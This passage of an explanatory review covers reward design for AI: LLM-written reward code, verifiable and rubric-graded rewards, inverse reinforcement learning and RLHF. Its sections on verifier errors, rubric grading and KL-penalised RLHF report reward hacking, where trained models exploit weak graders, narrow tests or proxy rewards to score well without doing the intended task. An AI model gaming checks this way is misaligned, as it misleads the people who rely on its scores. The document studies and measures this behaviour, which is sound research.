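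Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied how many steps ahead an agent could plan. The agent hunts for a worm at the end of one of three corridors, and whenever it eats the worm, another appears in a different corridor. The longest trip takes eight steps. If the only reward is 1 per worm, an agent that plans fewer steps ahead often finds no reward within reach and wanders at random. Sorg and colleagues added a bonus for actions the agent had not taken recently from the same square, which makes it search systematically. The bonus helped most at intermediate planning depths, where it sometimes helped as much as planning two more steps ahead. It made no difference to an agent that could not plan at all, which moves at random under any reward, or to one that could plan eight steps ahead.

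The effect was larger when the agent could see the worm only after reaching it. With the designer's own reward, it ate 0.0000086 worms per step, far fewer than the 0.006 it would have eaten by moving at random. With the best reward that Sorg and colleagues found, it ate 0.0745. That reward weighted eating at 0.147 and novelty at 0.989. An ideal agent that remembered which places it had already searched ate 0.115.

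Potential-based shaping keeps the optimal policy fixed. The optimal reward problem doesn't require this, because it scores a reward only by the behaviour that a particular agent reaches with it. A reward that suits a weak agent may therefore mislead a stronger one. A perfect planner with those weights would mostly pursue novelty, which the designer doesn't value. Anyone who upgrades the agent has to revisit the reward or use a method that adjusts it as the agent runs, such as the one in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010).

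### Reward code from language models

Searching over thousands of rewards is practical when each one is a few numbers. For a robot hand with many joints, someone first has to decide what the terms should be. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave this job to GPT-4, in a loop that became the standard method:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and writes 16 reward functions in Python.
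2. The system trains an agent on each one and scores the agent with a fitness function.
3. A program summarises how the fitness and each term of the best reward changed during training.
4. GPT-4 reads the summary and writes 16 revised versions.

The loop runs for five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran the whole search five times, for up to 400 training runs per task. GPT-4 needs the summary because it can't tell what to fix from the fitness score alone. If the summary shows that one term never changes during training, for example, GPT-4 can rescale or replace it. Eureka's rewards beat those written by experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks and helped train a simulated hand to spin a pen.

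Each benchmark came with its fitness function, so people had already defined success. Eureka also chose among its candidate rewards using the same measure as the final comparison. The results therefore show that a language model can find rewards that raise a given score, but not whether the score captures what people want.

Later systems improved the search. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranged the candidate rewards in a tree, so that the language model could return to an abandoned idea or combine parts of several good ones. Gao and colleagues compared methods on seven tasks, giving each method the same number of candidates, and scaled the scores so that the expert's reward got 1 and training directly on the fitness score got 0. With GPT-4o, RF-Agent averaged 2.68 and Eureka 2.00. Most of that apparent margin over the experts comes from one task, in which a robot arm opens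 a cabinet and the expert's reward barely works. Without that task, the averages would be about 1.34 for RF-Agent and 1.19 for Eureka. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, RF-Agent averaged 1.70 on the seven tasks, while Eureka averaged only 0.63, worse than the experts. Gao and colleagues note that RF-Agent still needs a full training run for every candidate.

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *RDA*, addressed agents that succeed at a task by the wrong means. They asked a simulated humanoid to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. Trained with Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw the package to the target instead. The fitness score counted this as a success, so nothing in Eureka's summaries revealed the problem. Their system, Reward Design Agent, uses a model that interprets images to identify, from videos of each trained agent, which parts of the instruction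 the agent failed to follow. When the humanoid pushed the package with its torso in one round, the system multiplied the reward for forward motion by a measure of contact that is zero unless both hands touch the package.

On four humanoid tasks, the resulting policies scored 0.70 for following the instruction, compared with 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for rewards written by people. Success rates were about the same as Eureka's. On 12 simpler tabletop tasks, the gap in following instructions was much smaller, 0.95 to 0.87. GPT-4.1 scored instruction following from videos of the results, while GPT-5 watched videos during the search. If both models miss the same kind of fault, neither the search nor the evaluation will catch it.

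Language models now write other parts of the training setup besides the reward. According to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, a system called Eurekaverse generates progressively harder obstacle courses, and the parkour skills learned on them transferred to a real robot. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) still uses Eureka's loop as a baseline, rerunning it with GPT-6 Astra.

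### Programs that check results

A checker needs no weights. It can compare the final answer to a maths problem with the known answer, run tests on a program, or confirm that each step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic. Training a language model on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits RLVR with driving the recent progress of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A checker takes little computation to run, applies the same test to every answer, and gives no reward for a persuasive explanation if the final answer is wrong.

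That certainty covers only whether the test was passed. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts lists, and the tests contain three lists. A program that stores the three sorted lists and returns the matching one will pass. The checker's result is correct, and the mistake is in the choice of tests. Similarly, if someone mistranslates a conjecture into formal language, a proof checker may certify a flawless proof of a different theorem. In the vase gridworld, "did the robot reach the charger?" is an exact test, and a robot that reaches the charger by driving through the vase passes it. People have to judge separately whether a test captures the aim.

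Researchers need to count accepted answers and correct answers separately to detect this kind of failure. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) defines the hacked share as the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose a checker accepts 50 out of 100 answers early in training, 40 of them correct, and later accepts 80 out of 100, 35 of them correct. The reward has risen from 0.5 to 0.8 while correctness has fallen, and the hacked share has risen from 20% to 56%.

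An answer can also be right for the wrong reasons, and a checker that scores only the answer won't detect this. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* used tasks built from executable rules, so that a program could score both the decision and the reasons for it exactly. It compared training on this exact reward with training on seven faulty versions, each of which corrupted one stage of the scoring. In one set of runs, the damage grew with the size of the checker's error, and it grew 2.3 times as steeply for checkers that accepted too much as for those that rejected too much. A plausible reason is that the model learns to repeat a wrongly accepted answer, whereas a wrongly rejected one only goes unrewarded. Rewards for the decision alone levelled off within a few steps, after which they gave the model little more to learn from.

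To check whether a policy is really improving, *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of checkers for robots, recommends scoring each saved version twice, once with the checker used in training and once with a panel of checkers that the policy has never trained against. If only the first score rises, the policy is probably learning to exploit the training checker's mistakes.

### Rubrics graded by a language model

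No program can check whether medical advice is sound, so developers have extended RLVR to such questions with rubrics, which list criteria specific to each question. Desirable criteria have positive weights and undesirable ones have negative weights. A language model judges whether each criterion holds. The reward is the total absolute weight of the desirable criteria met and the undesirable ones avoided, divided by the total absolute weight of all criteria.

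For example, a rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for advising an emergency call, 3 for naming two possible causes, and a weight of −2 to recommending a prescription drug, so that an answer earns 2 points by not recommending one. An answer that advises the call, names one cause and recommends no drug should get (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. If the grader mistakenly gives the 3 points for one cause, the answer gets 1.0, and naming a second cause would not raise its reward.

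Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B in others. They compared the graders with a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which took no part in training. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical and 76% of science criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both. Every 25 training steps, they calculated what share of the criteria newly credited by the grader, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

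| Grader | Subject | Share of new credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | Medicine | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | Science | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

The high starting figures suggest that the weak grader made many mistakes early on, and the rise shows that the model increasingly earned reward from those mistakes. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern when trained against the weak grader on medical questions. The panel can be wrong too, but results on a separate medical benchmark were consistent with its judgments. There, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong grader kept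 improving.

The graders made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, as in the chest pain example, points that an answer implied but never made, and statements on the right topic that did not match the specific claim. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, so a better grader seems to reduce all three kinds without eliminating any of them.

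A stronger grader costs more to run, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a way to tell when to stop training. The model writes answers with the rubric provided, and they measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers falls when the rubric is removed. This drop shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being given them. In training with the weak grader, the drop stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, although the weak grader's score was still rising. A developer could therefore use this measure to decide when to stop, without paying for a panel.

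Neither remedy adds a criterion that the rubric lacks. Even when the model was trained with the strong grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who compared the answers without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers covered more of the rubric points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

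## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

People can often do a task well without being able to list everything it requires. Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of driving in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They could drive competently but did not believe they could write down how a driver should trade off speed, following distance, lane choice and distance from pedestrians. Driving instructors teach this by demonstrating, and a machine can learn from demonstrations too.

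Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward that would explain someone's recorded behaviour, usually in an environment whose workings are known, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) traces the problem back to Rudolf Kálmán's work on control systems in 1964. Ng and Russell posed it for Markov decision processes in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and suggested using it to find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising, or to acquire a skill from someone who has it.

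A method can learn the skill without finding the reward. In the vase gridworld, any penalty above 3.25 points for breaking the vase explains why the owner takes the detour. A robot that infers a penalty of 4 and one that infers 400 will both take the detour, so both have a good policy there. In a room where the detour loses 10 more points than the short route, the robot that inferred 4 will break the vase.

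### Copying actions

The direct alternative to IRL is behavioural cloning, which trains a model to predict the person's action in each state. It needs no planning and no practice in the environment. However, small errors take the agent into states that the demonstrations never covered, where it makes more errors. Suppose a cloned policy goes wrong once in 1,000 steps and then stays lost. On average, it will be lost for about 5 steps of a 100-step task and about 19 steps of a 200-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of lost steps. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) points out that IRL avoids this problem because it fits a reward that ranks whole paths rather than single decisions.

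Copied actions also depend on the place where the person performed them. The owner's route of up, right, right and down is useless in a room where the charger is on the left. A reward for reaching the charger without breaking vases still applies there, because the robot can use it to plan a new route. Abbeel and Ng note that the field of reinforcement learning treats the reward as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a learned reward can also be used for a different agent, or for the same task with some extra states.

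In route planning, a reward function can be much smaller than a policy. In a town with 1,000 road segments and three possible turns from each, a reward for every turn takes 3,000 numbers, which work for any destination. A policy needs different turning probabilities for each destination, which takes 3 million numbers.

### Margins and sparsity

Many rewards fit the same behaviour, so each method needs a rule for choosing among them. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, which means that it "explains" any demonstration while revealing nothing. Ng and Russell began by working out which rewards make a known policy optimal. For rewards that depend only on the state, The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives their condition as

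(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every other action a

R lists the rewards of all the states, P₁ contains the transition probabilities under the person's actions, and Pₐ contains those under action a. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state if the person keeps acting the same way. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, the person's action leads to states at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action leads to.

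The condition is linear in R, so linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can search the rewards that satisfy it. Ng and Russell used two terms to choose among these rewards. The margin term favours rewards under which the person's action is better than the next best by as much as possible, and the size of the rewards is limited so that the margin can't grow indefinitely. The sparsity term subtracts λ times the total size of the rewards, which favours rewards that are zero in most states.

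These preferences can change which rewards are inferred. Suppose a person in a corridor of three squares always walks right and stays at the right-hand end, γ is 0.9, and rewards must lie between −1 and 1. If the rewards of the squares from left to right are a, b and c, the three margins add up to 3.8c − 1.8b − 2a. With no sparsity term (λ = 0), the best rewards are −1, −1 and 1. With λ between 2 and 3.8, they are 0, 0 and 1, which matches the natural interpretation that the person wants to reach the end. With λ above 3.8, every reward is zero again. The person's behaviour is the same in all three cases, and only the designer's choice of λ differs.

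Ng and Russell also gave a version that works from sampled paths. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe it as an important first step but not very practical. Imperfect demonstrators are also a problem, because if a person sometimes takes a worse route, there may be no reward function that makes their behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives.

### Matching feature counts

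Abbeel and Ng avoided having to find the right reward. They assumed that the true reward is linear, so that a policy's expected return is w · μ, where w is the list of weights and μ the policy's feature counts. If the learner's feature counts equal the person's, their returns are equal whatever the weights are. If the counts are only close, then

|w · μ(learner) − w · μ(person)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(learner) − μ(person)‖

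where ‖ ‖ is the ordinary length of a list of numbers treated as a vector. With weights of length at most 1 and counts within 0.1 of the person's, the learner's return is within 0.1 of the person's under the true reward, even though nobody knows that reward.

Their algorithm searches for such a policy as follows:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature counts.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the person beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
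3. Stop if that margin is small enough.
4. Otherwise, train a policy that is optimal for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

When the search stops, for any weights of length 1 or less, at least one policy in the collection scores almost as well as the person. The designer can pick a policy by inspection, or let the agent choose one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring its average counts as close as possible to the person's. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds and demonstrations needed depends on the number of features rather than the number of states.

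They tested this on a grid of 128 by 128 squares divided into 64 regions, about a tenth of which carried a reward. The algorithm approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, while methods that copied the expert's actions needed far more. In a driving simulator, one of the researchers demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, and the algorithm reproduced all five. One style was to hit as many cars as possible, and the algorithm learned this dangerous aim as readily as a safe one. The learned weight on collisions was 0.234 for that style and −0.077 for careful driving.

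The guarantee covers only the policy, not the weights. When the driver demonstrated staying in the middle lane and ignoring other cars, the selected weights gave collisions a small positive value, 0.0094. The driver hadn't been trying to hit other cars and hit them only because they were in the lane.

### Maximum entropy

Feature counts don't settle how the learner should behave either. If the person sometimes errs, many different mixtures of policies have the same counts as the demonstrations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose the mixture that assumes least. Among all probability distributions over paths whose average feature counts match the demonstrations, they took the one with the highest entropy, which is the most random. When moves always succeed, it has the form

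P(path) = exp(w · f) / Z

Here f is the path's feature counts, and Z is the sum of exp(w · f) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Boltzmann choice rule with β = 1, applied to whole paths.

The weights that make the demonstrations most probable are also the ones that match the feature counts. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the weights, is

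average feature counts in the demonstrations − expected feature counts under the model

A feature's weight goes up if the person encounters it more often than the model predicts, and down if less often. The adjustments stop when the observed and predicted counts match, at which point Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies. When moves have predictable outcomes, the search can't get stuck at a local optimum. For random environments, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

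Suppose a person walks to a door by one of two paths of five squares each. One is all road, and the other has a grass square in place of one of the road squares. The person takes the all-road path 9 times in 10. Four squares are road on either path, so they cancel, and the odds depend only on the square that differs:

P(all road) / P(with grass) = exp(w_road − w_grass) = 9

The road weight must therefore exceed the grass weight by ln 9, or about 2.2. If both weights start at zero, the model's walks average half a grass square, while the demonstrations average a tenth. The initial gradient is −0.4 for grass and +0.4 for road, and repeated small adjustments bring the weights to about −1.1 and +1.1. If both weights start at −5, they end at about −6.1 and −3.9, which fit the demonstrations equally well.

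A method that requires the person to be optimal cannot represent this walker. Both paths would have to be optimal, which makes the weights equal and predicts nothing about how often the walker takes each path. Maximum entropy IRL recovers the strength of the preference but not the absolute weights, which matter when paths differ in length. With weights of 0 for road and −2.2 for grass, the walker would rather add 50 road squares to the path than cross one grass square. With −1 and −3.2, adding three road squares to avoid the grass is worse than crossing it. Watching the walker choose between paths of different lengths would help determine the weights, though no observations can remove every ambiguity.

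Applying the choice rule to whole paths also gives different probabilities from applying it to one action at a time. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that chooses action by action gives the separate route one half and the other two a quarter each, and its probabilities change for the return journey.

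"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested its method on GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. It described each path by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. The models then predicted routes for 7,403 trips not used in training.

| Method | Average share of distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% of the distance correct |
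|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Margin-based IRL | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Choice rule applied to each action | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The gains were statistically significant. The learned costs also make the taxi drivers' preferences easier to interpret, because they express turns and road types as equivalent seconds of travel.

### Adversarial methods

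Most IRL methods have to solve a planning problem every time they adjust the reward, which takes a lot of computation in a large environment. Ho and Ermon questioned whether someone who only wants a good policy needs to learn a reward at all. They proved that running IRL and then training a policy on the resulting reward amounts to matching how often the demonstrator visits each state and takes each action there. The match is exact if nothing restricts or penalises the choice of reward. With limited demonstrations, an exact match would prevent the learner from doing anything the demonstrator happened not to do, so a practical method has to match more loosely.

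Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains two neural networks against each other. A discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, and the learner earns reward for pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every number of demonstrations tested, while behavioural cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning did better on a simple reaching task. It also needs no practice in the environment, whereas GAIL needs about as much as ordinary reinforcement learning.

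GAIL does not leave a usable reward behind. Once the learner imitates perfectly, the discriminator can only guess, and it outputs 0.5 for everything. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that a reward f could be read off from it:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + probability that the learner takes this action)

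In its simplest form, f ends up as the advantage (how much worse an action is than the best available one) plus a correction for randomness in the policy. Shaping with the ideal potential V\* gives the same reward, which works only in the original environment. If someone built a wall to the right of the start in the vase gridworld, a robot with this reward would push against the wall forever, because the reward would still be 0 for moving right and −3.25 for moving up.

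Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward g that depends only on the state and a shaping term:

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The shaping term can absorb the part of f that depends on the old layout. The term g provably equals the true reward plus a constant if the true reward also depends only on the state, moves always succeed, and the environment meets a condition on how its states connect.

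In one test, a learner had to reach a goal in a maze after the opening in the wall had moved to the other side. Only the method with a state-only reward reached it consistently. In another test, two legs of a simulated four-legged robot were disabled. Training on the learned reward gave a score of 130, compared with −59 for a policy copied from the intact robot and 316 for training on the true reward. However, on a standard running task where the environment didn't change, training on the state-only reward gave a lower score (892) than training on a reward that could also depend on actions (1,840).

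### One function for the reward and the policy

Adversarial training is often unstable, because each network is learning against a moving target. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, replaced the two networks with a single Q-function. Under the maximum entropy model, the policy follows directly from the Q-values, since the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). Rearranging the Bellman equation then gives the reward:

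r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × expected V(s′), where V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a))

The method adjusts the Q-function to make the implied rewards high on the demonstrated actions and the values of the starting states low. The second condition keeps it from assigning high Q-values to everything. In the basic theory, this problem has a single best solution.

A regulariser, an added penalty on the implied rewards, determines which of the equally good rewards the method returns. It can limit their range, make them vary smoothly, or penalise their squares. If we treat the walk to the door as one choice between two paths, Q-values of 2.2 for the road and 0 for the grass give the right odds, as does any other pair with the same difference. A very light penalty on squares selects about 0.22 for the road and −1.98 for the grass, which minimise the average squared reward over the person's own choices, but those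 choices give no evidence for this pair over the others.

With a single demonstration of a simulated humanoid, IQ-Learn scored 5,227, close to the expert's 5,313, while GAIL scored 233. On a hopping robot, its learned rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. That correlation doesn't show that the rewards would carry over to a changed robot, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that transfer is difficult because the rewards depend on the environment's dynamics. This limitation hardly matters to a designer who wants a policy for the same environment.

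### Route planning in Google Maps

Route planning suits IRL well because the map is known, drivers supply millions of demonstrations, and every new destination requires a new plan. The Google researchers modeled the world's road network as 200 million states and trained on 110 million trips. Their largest reward model had 360 million parameters, including a separate adjustment for every road segment, and the final training run took 1.4 GPU-years.

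Their planner considers all routes for the first few steps, then assumes the driver follows the best route from there. The method is margin-based if the planner does this for zero steps and becomes maximum entropy IRL if it does so for every step. Ten steps gave the most accurate predictions and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL. The researchers suggest that people may also plan this way, weighing nearby options carefully and approximating the rest.

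The baseline was travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. Worldwide, it predicted 42.8% of driving routes exactly, and the learned reward predicted 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. For mopeds and scooters, tested in nine metropolitan areas, the share rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, a relative gain of about 24%.

Most of the gain came from learning a detailed reward, and little came from the new planner. In the nine areas, the planner predicted 45.5% of driving routes with a simple linear reward and 50.3% with the largest model. The next-best IRL method was only 0.4% less accurate. Some of the learned detail corrects the map, as in Nottingham, where the map data marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed and the model learned to cancel the penalty.

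These figures measure agreement with what drivers did, which is not quite the same as what they wanted. Because the researchers could not remove every poor route from the data, they expect the model to have learned some preferences that users don't have. The drivers were also using navigation, so some trips may reflect the app's earlier suggestions.

### Inferring a constraint

Sometimes the task's reward is known but the constraints on what the agent may do are not. Inverse constrained learning infers these constraints from cases where a person passes up reward. In the vase gridworld, an owner who cared only about the written reward would rarely take the detour, so one who always takes it is probably avoiding something. A typical method finds the best policy under the constraints inferred so far, looks for things that this policy does and the person never does, and forbids the one that best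 explains the difference. It repeats this until the policy behaves like the person. It also has to keep the number of constraints small, or it could forbid everything the person happened not to do. A constraint is stricter than a penalty, because a robot that must not break vases will take a detour of any length. Demonstrations reveal a constraint only where obeying it reduces the reward. If the owner also avoids a corner that leads nowhere, the robot can't tell whether the corner is forbidden or merely useless.

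### Learned models of people, and language models

All the methods above assume a formula for how behaviour reflects the reward, such as optimal choice or the Boltzmann rule. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) learns this link from demonstrations paired with known rewards. It describes an earlier method by Shah and colleagues that trains a network to predict a person's policy from their reward, then adjusts the reward until the network's prediction matches a new policy. Learning the link from data can capture systematic mistakes that no standard formula describes, but it requires examples with known rewards, and new demonstrators must make the same kinds of mistakes as those in the examples.

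IRL also applies to language models. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and an answer written by a person is a demonstration. Ordinary fine-tuning on such answers is behavioural cloning, since it trains the model to predict each token from the text before it. In IQ-Learn, the numbers that the model calculates for each possible token, before it turns them into probabilities, serve as Q-values. When the method learns only from stored demonstrations and penalises squared rewards, the loss for each token is

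−ln P(token | text so far) + r² / 4α

where r is the implied reward of that token and α sets how weak the penalty is. The left-hand term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The penalty is what IRL adds: because r depends on V for the text that includes the new token, it ties each choice to what can follow. The resulting Q-values also give a reward for each token, which a developer could use to score other answers. Changed dynamics are less of a concern here than in robotics, because adding a token to a text always works in the same way.

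The adversarial approach also applies here. A discriminator learns to tell the model's answers from people's, and the model earns reward for answers the discriminator classifies as human. If human answers in the training set tend to be short, the discriminator may learn to favour short answers, whether or not the writers cared about length. Both approaches also need people who can write good answers, which is harder than recognising them.

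## Learning a reward from comparisons

People who could not write a good summary, or show a one-legged robot how to do a backflip, can often tell which of two attempts is better. Learning from comparisons needs only this ability. A person picks the better of two outcomes, a neural network called a reward model learns to predict such choices, and an agent trains using the network's output as its reward.

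*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found that people could compare outcomes consistently much more easily than they could score them consistently. On simulated robot tasks, a network also learned much better from comparisons than from exact total rewards, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely. On Atari games, neither kind of label was consistently better. Training may take thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to judge, so the reward model learns from a small number of judgements and estimates the reward for everything else the agent does.

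### From the choice rule to a training loss

If a person chooses between outcomes A and B by the Boltzmann choice rule, then

P(A over B) = exp(β × r(A)) / [exp(β × r(A)) + exp(β × r(B))]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(β × r(A)) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. Doubling β has the same effect on the probabilities as doubling every reward, so developers usually set β to 1 and let the scale of the rewards vary instead.

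The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's actual choice. For two answers to a prompt x, it is

loss = ln(1 + exp(r(x, rejected) − r(x, chosen)))

If the model scores the chosen answer 2 and the rejected one 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31. Training lowers the average loss over all the comparisons, adjusting the scores most where the model has ranked a pair wrongly.

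The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same loss as 2 and 1, and adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the loss, even if the amount differs from prompt to prompt. So an answer to a medical question that scores 5 isn't necessarily better than a poem that scores 3. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show that two reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt have the same best policy under the objective used to train language models, so the ambiguity does no harm there.

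### The experiments of 2017

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes in parallel: an agent practised with the current reward model, people compared pairs of video clips of its behaviour, and the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far. Each clip lasted one or two seconds. People could also call two clips equal, which counted as half a vote for each. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people almost never choose the worse clip when the other is much better. In practice, people sometimes make mistakes however large the difference, so the researchers assumed that 10% of responses were random.

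On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained with 1,400 comparisons that a program generated from the true reward did slightly better than agents trained directly on that reward, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success. On seven Atari games, training with 5,500 human comparisons per game gave mixed results. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing another car, and the agent did better than one trained by a similar algorithm on the game's score. In Q\*bert, where short clips are confusing, the agent never learned to beat the first level.

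This took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time per task and covered less than 1% of the agent's experience. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, using 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

The comparisons had to continue throughout training. When people's judgements covered only the agent's early behaviour, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. Some agents playing Pong then learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

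### Language models and the KL penalty

Researchers at OpenAI adapted the method to language models, first to continue and summarise texts and later to follow instructions in general. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as the method is known, usually has three stages:

1. Developers fine-tune a language model on good answers, often written by people.
2. The model writes pairs of answers, people choose between them, and a reward model learns from the choices. The reward model is often a copy of the language model with an added layer that outputs a single number.
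3. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

In 2022, OpenAI reported that human raters preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to a 175-billion-parameter model without comparable training, a result that *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites as a sign of RLHF's power. RLHF later became part of the training of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

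The reward model has learned from the answers of the fine-tuned model and may be badly wrong about very different ones. The third stage therefore charges the new model, π, for moving away from the fine-tuned one, which serves as the reference:

maximise: average r(x, y) − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the new model's answers y. If the new model always gives the same answer, and the reference model gives that answer 1% of the time, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. The penalty also discourages the new model from giving only a few stock answers.

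The policy that maximises this objective is

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / τ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for r and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes τ × ln Z(x) − τ × KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the best choice. It is a Boltzmann rule with 1/τ in place of β, weighted by how likely each answer was to begin with.

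An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows the effect of τ. A reference model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%, and their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy reward is 0.6 times the true quality, plus 0.4 for a superficial feature that only C has, so the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

| Penalty strength τ | A | B | C | Average proxy reward | Average quality |
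|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The proxy ranks the two common answers correctly, so at first the model improves by giving A instead of B. As the penalty weakens, the model gives C, the worst answer, more and more often. A check of the reference model's typical answers would probably have missed this problem.

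Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the formula for π\* to avoid training a separate reward model. Solved for the reward, the formula reads r(x, y) = τ × ln(π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + τ × ln Z(x). The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss. What remains is a loss on the language model's own probabilities:

loss = ln(1 + exp(τ × ln[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] − τ × ln[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)]))

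Training on this loss makes chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones, without any reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for standard RLHF's summaries. DPO still fits a reward implicitly, and that reward can be wrong. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), models trained by such direct methods can start to get worse before finishing one pass through the training data.

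### Measuring over-optimisation

In the example above, training against the proxy first raised the true quality and then lowered it. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Measuring it with people would take a huge number of judgements, because someone would have to assess the model again at every stage. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and called its output the "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

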